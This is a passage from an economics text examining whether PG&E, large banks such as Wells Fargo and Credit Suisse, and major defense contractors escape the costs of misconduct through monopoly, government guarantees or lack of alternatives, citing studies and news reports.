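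In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one count of unlawfully starting a fire. Sierra News Online's *PG&E Pleads Guilty to 84 Deaths Stemming From 2018 Camp Fire* puts the fine at $3.5 million, or about $42,000 for each death.

### Five years of probation

PG&E's probation, supervised by Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ended in January 2022. Alsup wrote in *Final Comments of District Court Upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation* (2022) that he "must acknowledge failure". While on probation, PG&E started at least 31 wildfires, which killed 113 people and burned nearly 24,000 buildings.

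Alsup traced the fires to decades of neglected tree clearance and estimated that PG&E was still at least seven years from catching up. The company had handed most of the work to contractors, which saved on salaries and let PG&E blame them in court when a tree they had missed fell on a line.

He also thought PG&E was too reluctant to turn the power off. In 2019 it began shutting down risky lines before windstorms, and its local distribution lines caused no fires in those storms. But customers complained about the blackouts, and PG&E changed its criteria to allow fewer shutoffs. In 2020 a tree fell on a distribution line during a windstorm and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people. Far more customers lost power in the shutoffs than would have lost a home in a fire, so complaints from captive customers pushed PG&E to be less safe.

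The Dixie Fire of July 2021 was harder to excuse. PG&E learned at dawn that two of the three customers on a remote line had lost power. Its crew took more than nine hours to find the cause, a tree leaning on a live wire, and by then the tree was burning. The third customer, a railroad, had backup batteries, so PG&E could have shut off the line without inconveniencing anyone. The fire became the second largest in California's history.

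Alsup doubted that he could extend probation beyond five years, and prosecutors did not ask him to. PG&E later settled the criminal cases over its 2019, 2020 and 2021 fires without another conviction.

### What happened to the company, its owners and the victims

PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing about $30 billion in claims from the Camp Fire and earlier fires. American bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while a court sorts out its debts, so PG&E kept supplying power. It left bankruptcy in July 2020 after agreeing to pay $25.5 billion: $13.5 billion to a trust for fire victims, $11 billion to insurers and investors who had bought insurers' claims, and $1 billion to local governments.

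PG&E's shares fell from about $48 just before the Camp Fire to under $4 in October 2019. They stood at $12.63 in late October 2026, according to InTickers' *PG&E Corporation (PCG) Stock Analysis*, so anyone who had held a share throughout had lost about three-quarters of their money. But PG&E had issued so many new shares by then that the whole company was worth about $28 billion, slightly more than the $25 billion it was worth before the fire. The shareholders' loss came mainly from legal claims and the new shares PG&E issued to pay them, so little of it was a reputational penalty.

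The chief executive, Geisha Williams, left two weeks before the bankruptcy filing. Her successor left as PG&E emerged from bankruptcy, and most of the board changed too. Prosecutors charged no individual over the Camp Fire.

Half of the victims' $13.5 billion was in PG&E stock. The trust was promised $6.75 billion in shares, but the roughly 478 million it received were worth about $4.5 billion at the $9.50 that new investors paid in June 2020. To make up the difference, the trust had to wait for the share price to reach about $14. It eventually paid about 70 percent of the value of approved claims. In the meantime the victims, like the states that depended on tobacco payments, had a financial interest in the success of the company that had harmed them.

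### Why nobody replaced PG&E

Someone has to keep a power grid running continuously, so a court could not close PG&E the way it can close an accounting firm, whose clients will find another. The practical question for California was therefore who should own PG&E's wires.

State and local officials proposed new owners for PG&E during the bankruptcy. San Francisco offered $2.5 billion for the wires within the city, and PG&E refused. The mayor of San Jose wanted to turn the whole company into a customer-owned cooperative, and a state senator's bill for public ownership failed. Governor Gavin Newsom threatened a state takeover but later accepted PG&E's plan, with tighter oversight. In a takeover, the state would have had to buy the grid and might have become responsible for future fires.

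The legislature passed a law in 2020 that allows a nonprofit called Golden State Energy to take over if PG&E loses its license, and PolicyRisk's *California SB 254* notes that the 2025 wildfire law still provides for this. The CPUC adopted a six-step process that could end in revoking the license. It put PG&E on the first step in 2021 for trimming trees on the wrong lines, and took it off in late 2022. Alsup wanted to split off the areas with the greatest fire danger into a separate utility, but nobody has done so. Such a utility would have the most dangerous lines and relatively few customers to pay for them.

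San Francisco is still trying to leave PG&E by buying its local grid. KQED's *San Francisco's Breakup With PG&E Could Cost $22.5 Billion, Utility Tells State* reported in October 2026 that the city valued the grid at about $3.4 billion. PG&E wanted $13.9 billion for the property and another $8.6 billion for the damage and expense of separating it. The city attorney said San Francisco had suffered 40 large blackouts since a huge one the previous December. The CPUC will set the grid's value, so even a city of 800,000 people needs a regulator's help to change its supplier.

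### Making fires expensive

California law held PG&E financially responsible for fires, which its customers could not do. Under a doctrine called inverse condemnation, a utility must compensate owners for property that its equipment burns, even if it acted reasonably and followed its safety plan (Firehouse, 2026). Under this form of strict liability, victims need to prove what caused the fire but not that anyone was careless.

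Suppose a utility could cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion fire from 3 percent to 1 percent by spending $100 million a year on tree clearance. The work would prevent $200 million of expected damage a year, so it would be worth doing. If victims had to prove carelessness and succeeded in only 40 percent of cases, the work would save the company just $80 million a year in expected payments, less than it cost, and the company would be better off skipping it. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, so the company would save the full $200 million.

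That holds only if the company pays the bill itself. If customers or the state cover three-quarters of it, the company saves $50 million and again has no financial reason to clear the trees. Bankruptcy has a similar effect, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth.

Strict liability also failed to prevent decades of neglect, although California courts had applied it to private utilities since at least 1999. PG&E's managers may have underestimated how large fires could become, or assumed that customers would pay for the damage. Relying on customers to pay became much riskier in November 2017, when the CPUC refused to let another utility, San Diego Gas & Electric, charge customers $379 million for fires in 2007.

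### Who pays now?

After PG&E's bankruptcy filing, lenders and investors worried that the next big fire could ruin any of California's three large private electric utilities. A 2019 law, Assembly Bill 1054, created a wildfire fund to pay claims above the larger of $1 billion and a utility's required insurance. In 2025, fires in Los Angeles County threatened to exhaust it, and Senate Bill 254 added a second account. The figures in the table come from *SB 254* (2025), a California State Assembly analysis written for legislators.

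| | Customers | Shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Original fund, about $21 billion | Half, through a charge on bills until 2035 | Half |
| Extension, up to $18 billion | $9 billion, by continuing the charge through 2045 | $300 million a year from 2029 through 2045, plus $3.9 billion if needed |

The charge is about half a cent per kilowatt-hour, so a household that uses 500 kilowatt-hours a month pays about $2.50. PG&E's shareholders owe 47.85 percent of the new shareholder contributions, or about $144 million a year.

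A utility has to repay the fund for claims that the CPUC decides it incurred unreasonably, though the 2019 law capped most repayments. If the utility held a valid safety certificate when the fire started, the CPUC presumes that it acted reasonably unless someone raises serious doubt. To get a certificate, a utility needs an approved fire plan that it is carrying out, a safety committee on its board, and executive pay tied to safety, but not a good fire record. *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate* (Dalton, 2022) reports that PG&E received a new certificate as its probation was ending.

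The repayment rules have not been fully tested yet. In July 2026 PG&E asked to recover nearly $700 million of its Dixie Fire costs from customers, arguing that a stray drone had grounded firefighting aircraft (Maxwell (2026), in *PG&E Blames Rogue Drone for Escalating Dixie Fire*).

The 2025 law also bars the three utilities from earning a shareholder return on the first $6 billion of new fire-safety equipment. If shareholders would otherwise have funded half of it and earned a 10 percent return, customers would save about $300 million in the first year after all the equipment was in service.

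Lenders can still penalize PG&E by charging it more interest, but customers pay much of that interest through their rates. Newsom's administration estimated that each 1 percent increase in utilities' financing costs adds about $5 to a monthly bill, according to the Assembly analysis. In August 2026 Newsom asked legislators to limit what utilities owe for fires, but the bill stalled because lawmakers thought it did too little for victims (Austin, 2026). PG&E then put off about $2 billion of investment planned for 2027 (Vacar and Rasmus, 2026), and the rating agency Fitch lowered its outlook for the company. PG&E's chief executive, Patti Poppe, warned that inaction would become "increasingly expensive for our customers" (DiGangi, 2026).

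Customers already pay a lot. *Wildfire Costs Are Already in California Power Bills* (Savage, 2026) reports, using CPUC figures, that wildfire costs, including prevention, made up $29, or 14 percent, of PG&E's typical monthly household bill in January 2026. According to *PG&E posts $2.6 billion in profits as it seeks 30% rate hike* (2026), a press release from the advocacy group Affordable Energy Campaign, rates had risen 69 percent in a decade and nearly one in four customers was behind on payments. The $2.6 billion in the title was the utility's profit for the first nine months of 2026, its highest for that period in at least five years.

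### Is PG&E safer?

PG&E's fire record has improved since 2021. After the Dixie Fire began, the company adjusted equipment in dangerous areas to cut the power faster when something touches a line. PG&E reported that fires started by lines with these settings were 68 percent less common in 2022 than they were on average from 2018 to 2020. The Mosquito Fire still burned nearly 77,000 acres in September 2022, and in July 2026 the CPUC was considering a $22 million settlement over it (CBS News). PG&E says its equipment started no major wildfire from 2023 through 2025.

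Wet winters helped in some of those years, and a few seasons are not enough to judge the risk of rare disasters. But the new settings have a clear physical effect, and Alsup concluded that they would have prevented the Dixie Fire.

The credit is harder to assign. Alsup had urged PG&E to shut off lines before windstorms, the CPUC was watching it more closely, and new managers had taken over. The prospect of paying for another Camp Fire probably mattered more than the criminal fines, which were tiny by comparison. Yet PG&E adopted the faster settings only after the Dixie Fire started, two and a half years after fire claims bankrupted it. The change mostly meant adjusting equipment it already had.

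## Do government guarantees shield big banks from the cost of scandal?

PG&E's customers had no other power lines to use, while a bank's customers can usually choose among several rivals in the same town. A bank is also unusually vulnerable if customers leave, because it has lent out most of the money they deposited. But governments insure deposits, and lenders expect governments to rescue the largest banks. Both forms of support could limit a bank's losses from a scandal.

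### How guarantees calm creditors

Depositors discipline a bank by withdrawing their money, or asking for more interest, when they think it might fail. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, generally repays up to $250,000 per depositor if a bank fails. Most households therefore have no financial reason to worry about their bank.

*Deposit Inflows and Outflows in Failing Banks* (Martin, Puri and Ufier, 2018) used daily records of individual accounts at one troubled bank. It found that uninsured depositors left after bad news from regulators and that deposit insurance reduced withdrawals. According to Banking Dive, an FDIC study of three large banks that failed in the spring of 2023 similarly found that depositors with $250,000 or less generally did not run, while the largest depositors were the most likely to.

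*Bank Financial Restatements and Market Discipline* (2018) reports that depositors also withdrew money from banks that had to correct their published figures. Uninsured depositors withdrew more, and withdrawals were smaller at larger banks, perhaps because of government guarantees.

Bondholders have no insurance, so they charge a bank more interest than they would charge the US government. The difference, called the spread, should rise when the bank becomes riskier, but an implicit guarantee weakens this reaction. Suppose an investor lends a bank $100 for a year and will lose all of it if the bank fails without a rescue. A scandal then raises the chance of failure from 1 percent to 2 percent. The table shows the extra interest needed to cover the investor's expected loss.

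| Chance of a rescue if the bank fails | Before the scandal | After the scandal |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 87% | $0.13 | $0.26 |
| 95% | $0.05 | $0.10 |

Without a guarantee, the scandal costs the bank an extra $1 for every $100 it borrows. If investors think a rescue is 95 percent likely, the extra cost is five cents.

Both kinds of guarantee work by removing the fear of losing money. They give customers no reason to stay with a bank that has disgusted or cheated them.

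### What the largest banks paid for risk

*The End of Market Discipline?* (Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, 2022) is the main test of whether lenders overlook risk at the largest banks. The paper uses monthly spreads on American corporate bonds from 1990 to 2020, covering about 400 financial firms and 1,800 other companies. It classifies a financial firm as large if its assets put it in the top tenth that year. Its main measure of risk is how many standard deviations the value of a firm's assets would have to fall before the firm could no longer cover its debts.

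From 1990 through 2011, a 10 percent increase in a financial firm's risk raised its spread, the extra interest it paid compared with the government, by 4.6 percent on average, but by only 0.85 percent if the firm was one of the largest. For a firm that owed $1 billion at a spread of 1 percentage point, the extra risk would add $460,000 a year in interest if it was a typical financial firm and $85,000 if it was one of the largest.

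Acharya and colleagues found that large companies outside finance did not borrow on better terms than small ones, which suggests that the advantage of large financial firms doesn't come simply from being more diversified or having bonds that are easier to sell. The largest financial firms' spreads also moved with the prospect of a rescue. They rose more than smaller firms' spreads after the government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapse in September 2008, and fell more after it rescued another investment bank, Bear Stearns, and after it set up its bailout program.

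Even so, investors trusted an expected rescue less than an explicit guarantee. From October 2008 the FDIC guaranteed some new bonds for a fee, and sixteen companies in the sample had both guaranteed and ordinary bonds. Spreads on the guaranteed bonds were 90 percent lower than on the same company's other bonds.

In testimony to the US Senate, Anginer (2014) estimated that the implicit guarantee lowered the largest institutions' borrowing rates by an average of about 0.3 percentage points from 1990 to 2012, saving them a combined $30 billion a year on average. The savings peaked at more than $150 billion in 2009.

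### Did the reforms end the guarantee?

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tried to make rescues unnecessary. Large banks had to write "living wills" explaining how they could go through bankruptcy without causing a wider crisis. The FDIC also gained the power to take over a large banking group that was failing, impose losses on the parent company's shareholders and bondholders, and keep the group's banks open.

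Acharya and colleagues found no significant difference between large and small financial firms in how their spreads responded to risk from 2012 to 2020. The earlier gap did not return when the pandemic hit in spring 2020. A previous draft (Acharya, Anginer and Warburton 2014), which had only two years of data from after the Dodd-Frank Act, had concluded that the reforms changed little.

Investors still expect rescues. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, estimated the chance of a bailout from the share prices, debt prices and accounts of six of the largest American banks, including Wells Fargo. According to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025), they put the chance that the government would let such a bank's creditors take losses at about 5 percent before the 2008 crisis and 10 to 20 percent afterward. A bailout was still about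 87 percent likely on average.

Berndt and colleagues found that this modest change made borrowing from professional investors about 170 percent more expensive for these banks, for a given risk of insolvency. The table shows a similar increase. When the chance of a rescue falls from 95 to 87 percent, the investor's chance of bearing the loss rises from 5 to 13 percent, so the extra interest rises by 160 percent. Even then, a scandal costs the bank only 13 percent of what it would cost an unprotected bank.

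The two studies may not conflict. Acharya and colleagues measured percentage changes in spreads, and in the table a doubling of risk doubles the extra interest whether or not the investor expects a rescue. Their test could therefore miss a guarantee that reduces every expected loss by the same proportion, unless the spread also contained a fixed part, such as compensation for holding a bond that is hard to sell. Their result is good evidence that the guarantee weakened after 2012, but weaker evidence that it disappeared.

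The guarantee seems to have lasted in Europe as well. In *Systemic at Home*, Deen and Dimitrov (2026) studied the price of insurance against bank default and found that large European banks still have a funding advantage. But they found no evidence that being on the official list of globally important banks lowers a bank's costs.

The bank failures of 2023 tested the reforms. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on March 10 and Signature Bank two days later. The US government then protected all their depositors, including those with balances far above the insurance limit. In the week ending March 15, deposits rose by $120 billion at the 25 largest American banks and fell by $108 billion, or 1.9 percent, at the rest, according to Axios' *Small bank deposits fall, but not by much* (2023). The top 25 included some large regional banks, so the giants may have gained even more. Zhang (2026) points out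 that in the panic "nobody seemed to bother" with living wills or the new takeover powers.

So frightened depositors moved toward the banks they thought the government would save. None of this evidence concerns scandals directly, though. A guarantee can reduce the harm a scandal does to a bank only to the extent that the scandal makes people fear for their money.

### Wells Fargo's unwanted accounts

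Wells Fargo, one of the four largest American banks, set sales targets that many of its branch employees could not meet honestly. Employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The Los Angeles Times described the pressure in 2013, but the scandal drew national attention only in September 2016, when regulators fined the bank $185 million. The fine equaled about 19 hours of the bank's 2015 revenue of $85.1 billion. The bank also had to refund customers about $5 million.

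The first count was about two million accounts, and a later review raised it to 3.5 million. Wells Fargo had also wronged other customers, for instance by charging drivers for car insurance they did not need. In 2020 it paid $3 billion to settle federal investigations into the sales practices.

Wells Fargo's chief executive, John Stumpf, resigned in October 2016 after giving up more than $40 million in stock. That month the consulting firm cg42 surveyed 1,000 of the bank's customers. *Wells Fargo's Scandal Could End Up Costing Bank $8 Billion* (Shen, 2016) reports that 14 percent said they had already decided to leave, and up to 30 percent might look at other banks. From these answers, cg42 forecast that Wells Fargo could lose as much as $212 billion in deposits, or 17 percent, within 18 months.

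Wells Fargo's deposits rose by 10.89 percent between June 2016 and June 2018, according to FDIC data reported by Bankrate, rather than falling by about 17 percent as forecast. The number of customers who used the bank for their main checking account also grew year over year in each of the five quarters through the end of 2018.

Some customers left or stayed away. Shen reports that account openings at Wells Fargo slowed in the first weeks. About 18 percent of the bank's branches lost deposits in the following year, while competitors' deposits grew faster than before. Without the scandal, Wells Fargo might have grown by more than 11 percent. But the forecast was wrong even about the direction of the change, mainly because it relied on what people said about six weeks after the scandal broke.

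### Borrowers who went elsewhere

The Wells Fargo scandal damaged trust in banks more than it damaged the bank's deposits. *Trust as an Entry Barrier* (Yang, 2021) compares counties before and after the news broke, measuring each county's exposure by Wells Fargo's share of local bank deposits in 2015. Where that share was one standard deviation (10.4 percentage points) higher, the proportion of Gallup respondents who said they trusted banks fell by an extra 3 percentage points, from an average of about 30 percent.

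People in those counties also became more likely to get a mortgage from a company that handles the whole application online, such as Quicken Loans. The increase was 0.12 percentage points, or about one borrower in 800. Because online lenders had less than 8 percent of the market, that was a relative gain of about 2 percent. In the version published in 2025, which covers a longer period, the figure is 4 percent, according to a press release from UC Davis, where Yang teaches.

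To check whether big banks were simply retreating from mortgages, Yang repeated the test with JPMorgan Chase's share of deposits. Counties where that bank was prominent showed no such shift to online lenders. Interest rates did not explain the shift either, and banks did not start rejecting more applications.

Other banks also lost mortgage customers in the exposed counties, although they had not opened the fake accounts. If a scandal makes people distrust a whole industry, a dominant firm shares the damage with the rivals its customers might have switched to.

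It is less clear whether distrust generally drives people to financial technology. *Trust in Traditional Finance and Consumer Fintech Adoption* (Okat, Paaso and Pursiainen, 2025) used two online experiments and a survey of Dutch households, and found no consistent evidence that trust in banks affects interest in products such as cryptocurrencies and automated investment advice. It did not study mortgages, so its result casts more doubt on the general explanation than on what happened in Wells Fargo's counties.

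Total bank deposits barely changed in the exposed counties, although Yang thought some money might have moved from Wells Fargo to other banks. The UC Davis release suggests that deposit insurance kept savers calm. The effort of switching banks could explain the result just as well, because people with checking accounts stay with their bank if they do nothing, whereas mortgage applicants have to choose a lender anyway.

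### Depositors with a conscience

Insured depositors sometimes leave a bank over a scandal that poses no risk to their money. In 2016, protesters tried to stop the Dakota Access oil pipeline, whose planned route crossed major rivers and Native American burial grounds, and then targeted the banks financing it. *Depositors Disciplining Banks* (Homanen, 2018) compared American branches of nine of those banks with branches of other banks.

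In the year to June 2017, deposits at the pipeline banks grew 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less than they otherwise would have. The effect was larger in the states the pipeline crossed and in counties where more people believed in climate change. Large uninsured deposits did not clearly change, so the people who left were probably ordinary savers acting on principle. The result held without Wells Fargo, one of the nine pipeline banks, which was going through its own scandal at the time.

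Homanen estimated that the banks missed out on $16.5 billion to $22 billion of deposits. The true figure could be half that, because money that moves from a pipeline bank to a comparison bank is counted twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. The affected branches held about $1.1 trillion of deposits, which usually grew by around 8 percent a year, so the boycott slowed deposit growth but did not reduce the total.

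Homanen matched 140 cases of banks involved in tax evasion, corruption or environmental scandals with the banks' quarterly accounts, using data from 31 countries between 2010 and 2016. Deposit growth was 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points lower in the quarter after a scandal. The average bank's deposits grew by 1.4 percent a quarter, so the drop was typically about as large as one quarter's growth. Environmental scandals had the largest effect.

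These results are somewhat at odds with Karpoff's view that customers overlook harm to strangers. Most of the depositors who left did not live beside the pipeline, and their bank had not harmed them. But a loss of about 2 percent is small enough for a bank to ignore if the business that caused it is profitable.

Leaving a bank can be harder for large customers than for small ones. Seattle's city council voted in February 2017 to stop banking with Wells Fargo because of the pipeline and the fake accounts. The city renewed its contract the following year because no other bank had offered to take on all the work.

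### The Federal Reserve stops the bank from growing

In February 2018 the US Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. Sweet (2025), in *Wells Fargo let out of the doghouse as Fed lifts restrictions*, notes that no bank had faced such a cap before. To have the cap lifted, Wells Fargo had to fix its culture and rebuild its risk management and compliance departments. It also agreed to replace four directors that year.

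A limit on assets restrains nearly everything a bank does. A $1 billion deposit adds $1 billion in cash or loans to a bank's assets, so a bank at its limit must refuse the deposit or get rid of other assets. Wells Fargo could still replace old loans with new ones and raise its fees. But when deposits poured into American banks during the pandemic, it had to turn away some business customers' money. The Federal Reserve made an exception in 2020 for emergency loans to small businesses.

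The bank at first expected the cap to cost it $300 million to $400 million of profit in 2018 and hoped to satisfy the regulator within about a year, but it took more than seven. In March 2019 employees told the New York Times that managers were still pressing them to meet unrealistic goals, and Stumpf's successor, Tim Sloan, resigned that month. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025, when Sloan's permanent successor, Charlie Scharf, was running the bank.

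Other large American banks increased their assets by between 18.5 and 141.8 percent from the end of 2017 to early 2025, according to *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*, while Wells Fargo's barely moved. The highest figure appears to reflect the merger that created Truist, so the lowest is a safer guide. If Wells Fargo had grown by 18.5 percent, it would have had about $360 billion more in assets by 2025. Banks commonly earn around 1 percent a year on their assets, so the extra assets would have added about $3.6 billion to annual profit. If the gap widened steadily, the bank gave up about $13 billion in profit over those years, about 70 times its 2016 fine.

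That is only a rough estimate. After the scandal, Wells Fargo might have grown more slowly than its rivals even without the cap, and it used some of the money it could not put into growth to buy back shares, which offset part of shareholders' loss. Even so, the cap probably cost more than all the deposits that customers withdrew in protest.

Because Wells Fargo was too big to fail, closing it or fining it so heavily that it might collapse would have endangered the whole financial system. The cap also avoided this risk, since it took away the bank's future growth without making it less safe. And because each year of delay cost the bank more, the cap gave it a continuing reason to fix its problems, which a fine would not have done once it was paid.

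On the other hand, the cap protected rivals from competition by Wells Fargo, and the bank's slow progress suggests that even so large a penalty could not reform it quickly. When the cap ended, Scharf announced a $2,000 award for each of the bank's 215,000 employees, a total of $430 million, which was more than twice the original fine. On March 5, 2026, the Federal Reserve ended the order it had issued alongside the cap. According to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026), this was the bank's last public consent order, a published agreement requiring it to correct specific failings.

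### Why did the customers stay?

Government guarantees are a poor explanation for why Wells Fargo's customers stayed, because the scandal gave them little reason to fear for their deposits. The bank made $5.6 billion in the quarter when the news broke, so even a depositor with $1 million who doubted the government would rescue the bank had no reason to think it would fail. Guarantees may have prevented a panic, but there was no sign of one coming.

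Switching costs fit the facts better. Moving a checking account means redirecting wages, bills and automatic payments, and Bankrate cites a 2015 survey in which 60 percent of adults who had never changed banks thought switching would be at least somewhat difficult. Wells Fargo also had 7,800 locations and more than 13,000 cash machines, which a small local bank could not match. Many customers may also have felt the scandal did not concern them, since early estimates suggested that it had directly affected only about 3 percent of customers.

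European evidence helps separate the two explanations. In *Deposit Insurance, Bank Ownership, and Depositor Behavior*, Atmaca, Kirschenmann and colleagues (2023) studied a troubled bank that the state nationalized and later sold. Nationalization slowed withdrawals among people who trusted the government. Raising the insurance limit from 20,000 to 100,000 encouraged people below the new limit to deposit more. Guarantees therefore matter when a bank is in danger, but depositors with low switching costs moved their money most.

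Customers of UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, withdrew money during the 2008 crisis. According to Homanen, a study by Brown, Guin and Morkoetter found that insured households were no less likely to withdraw, and that switching costs held customers back whether or not their savings were insured. The researchers suspected that some customers left because they disapproved of UBS's conduct, as the pipeline protesters did later.

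Guarantees therefore probably protected Wells Fargo more from its bondholders' reaction than from its depositors'. Bondholders have no accounts to move and reconsider the interest rate they demand each time the bank borrows, so it is the chance of a rescue that weakens their reaction to a scandal. In the condition for honesty, switching costs kept λ low among depositors, and the implicit guarantee kept it low among lenders.

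### Why Credit Suisse's clients left

Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, was on the international list of banks whose failure could damage the world's financial system. Its assets at the end of 2022 equaled about two-thirds of Switzerland's annual economic output. Clients had reason to expect a rescue, but the bank still lost clients, which suggests that expecting a rescue is not enough to keep them.

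Credit Suisse had been through years of scandal. In 2020 its chief executive resigned after the bank was found to have spied on former executives. In 2021 it froze $10 billion of clients' money in funds linked to Greensill, a finance company that had collapsed, and lost about $5.5 billion when the investment firm Archegos defaulted. That October it paid nearly $475 million to settle charges over corrupt loans to Mozambique.

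Rumors that Credit Suisse was about to fail spread online in October 2022. By the end of the year, customers had withdrawn 138 billion Swiss francs, more than a third of the deposits the bank had held three months earlier. In March 2023, days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, Credit Suisse's largest shareholder ruled out investing more, and withdrawals sped up again.

Many of Credit Suisse's clients were wealthy people and companies with far more in their accounts than the 100,000 francs that Swiss deposit insurance covers. Such clients often use several banks already, so they can move millions quickly. Wells Fargo's typical customer, by contrast, had an insured balance and would have had to redirect several automatic payments to switch banks.

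The scandals also did different kinds of damage. Wells Fargo cheated its customers but stayed very profitable, while Credit Suisse showed that it could not judge risks and lost 7.3 billion francs in 2022. Credit Suisse's clients had reason to doubt that it would survive, and once some left, the rest had more reason to follow. It is therefore hard to separate the part of the outflow that was a penalty for misconduct from the part that was fear of further losses.

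A government might not rescue a bank even when clients expect it to, and a client who doubts the rescue loses almost nothing by leaving early. A client with 10 million francs in the bank and a 1 percent chance of losing half of it faces an expected loss of 50,000 francs by staying, while moving the money might take a few hours.

On March 19, 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to buy Credit Suisse for about 3 billion francs. The government guaranteed central bank loans of up to 100 billion francs and agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses. UBS gave up the loss guarantee that August without having used it. The Niskanen Center's *Bailouts forever* describes how the authorities arranged this rescue instead of using the procedures they had developed since 2008 for winding up a large failing bank.

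The state protected Credit Suisse's depositors but not its owners. Depositors who had stayed lost nothing, while shareholders received less than half of what their shares had been worth two days earlier. Regulators also wiped out 16 billion francs of the bank's riskiest bonds, a decision that a Swiss court ruled unlawful in October 2025. The sale to UBS ended Credit Suisse's independence and left Switzerland with one giant bank instead of two, so clients who are unhappy with UBS now have fewer alternatives.

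## Do governments stop buying from defense contractors that defraud them?

American weapons makers have merged, much as Switzerland's two giant banks did. In a February 2022 report on competition, the US Defense Department counted five aerospace and defense prime contractors, which sell directly to the government and hire subcontractors, down from 51 in the 1990s. The five are Lockheed Martin, RTX, Boeing, General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman. The number of companies making tactical missiles fell from 13 to three. The department had encouraged the mergers after the Cold War, when it had less to spend. Many factories survived under new owners, so the mergers reduced the number of rival bidders more than the number of production lines.

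Unlike an airline or a bank client, the government can prosecute a contractor that cheats it and bar the firm from all federal contracts. But if it bars the only maker of a missile, it can no longer buy that missile.

### How the government bars a contractor

The government can suspend or debar a firm, and either step normally stops the whole executive branch from giving it new contracts. A suspension requires only adequate evidence of misconduct, such as an indictment, and is meant to last while an investigation or court case is under way. A debarment requires stronger proof, such as a conviction, and generally lasts no more than three years.

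Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.4*, an agency's "suspending and debarring official" decides whether to exclude a contractor. The purpose is to protect the government rather than to punish, so the official asks whether the government can trust the firm with contracts now. The firm has to prove this "present responsibility". The official considers, among other things, whether the firm reported the misconduct, repaid the money, disciplined the people responsible and adopted new controls. The rules do not define "present responsibility". When someone proposed adding a definition, the officials revising the rules replied that the government had already considered the idea (Federal Register, 2025).

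The test is a reasonable way to protect the government, since a reformed supplier is safe to buy from, but it makes debarment a weak deterrent. A firm can cheat without risking much future business if it expects to fire the culprits and install new controls before the official decides.

Even a barred firm can keep working for the government. Agencies may let it finish its existing contracts, which can take years for a ship or an aircraft, though they normally may not extend them. The head of an agency can also award the firm new work by stating a "compelling reason" in writing. Instead of barring a firm, officials can sign an administrative agreement with it, in which the firm typically promises reforms and accepts outside checks in return for staying eligible. Officials can also do nothing, because the rules do not require them to exclude a firm even when they have grounds to, according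 to the Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors*.

### Do large contractors get off lightly?

The best-known test is *Defense procurement fraud, penalties, and contractor influence* (Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk, 1999). It compares how the share prices of the 100 largest defense contractors and of firms outside the top 100 reacted to press reports of investigations, indictments and suspensions for military procurement fraud.

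On average, the accused firms' shares fell. Firms outside the top 100 contractors lost market value and then government revenue, and the size of their losses depended on how much of their revenue came from government contracts. Firms in the top 100 had negligible changes in both. The difference in share price changes remained after controlling for firm size, type of fraud and past offenses.

This result may arise because top-100 contractors have political influence, for instance from employing people in many congressional districts, or because they make things that nobody else can supply. Ranking contractors by contract value does not show which explanation is right. Karpoff and colleagues first circulated the paper in 1997, while the mergers were still under way, so the largest contractors are probably harder to replace now.

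More recent evidence suggests that agencies do react to fraud, but slowly. *Fraud Allegations and Government Contracting* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) examined 296 whistleblower allegations made between 2000 and 2012 under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. After an allegation, agencies did not reduce the total value of their contracts with the accused firm, but they replaced about 14 percent of its cost-plus contracts with fixed-price ones. Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays the firm's reported costs plus a profit margin, so the firm can increase its payment by exaggerating its costs. A fixed-price contract prevents this because the payment does not depend on reported costs.

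It was reasonable for agencies to wait, because the government declines to pursue most such cases. Once an investigation ended in a settlement, agencies cut the value of their contracts with the firm by about 15 percent. For a firm that gets 40 percent of its revenue from the government, that cut would reduce total revenue by 6 percent. Von Meyerinck and colleagues found a relative fall of 7 to 8 percent at companies sued by their shareholders, so the government seems to punish fraud about as much as other customers do. However, the 15 percent is an average, and the largest contractors may have lost less.

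The government rarely bars large firms from contracts. *Federal Contractor Misconduct* (2002), a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, looked at 43 large contractors. Courts had convicted 16 of them of a total of 28 crimes since 1990, but the government had suspended or debarred only one. It suspended General Electric's aircraft division for five days after the division pleaded guilty to diverting millions of dollars in military aid.

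POGO also keeps a public database of nearly 2,500 cases of proven or alleged misconduct at 206 large contractors, including pollution and labor violations as well as fraud. Lockheed Martin and Boeing are among the firms with the most cases. When the database held about 2,100 resolved cases, POGO calculated that only about 7 percent were criminal prosecutions and an employee had gone to jail in about 2 percent.

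Large firms have more chances to commit fraud. According to POGO, the top 100 contractors received 59 percent of the $666 billion that the government awarded in fiscal year 2020. If fraud occurred in one contract in 1,000 at every firm, a firm with 5,000 contracts would average five frauds, while a firm with 100 contracts would have a 90 percent chance of none. A long list of cases is therefore poor evidence that a large contractor is less honest than a small one. But having more contracts cannot explain why large firms lose less after each fraud, as Karpoff and colleagues found.

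The government suspended the oil company BP in 2012, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, and kept it suspended for over 15 months. BP was a top-100 contractor with considerable political influence, but other companies could also supply fuel. A lack of alternatives may therefore protect contractors more than influence does, though this is only one case.

### Boeing's stolen documents

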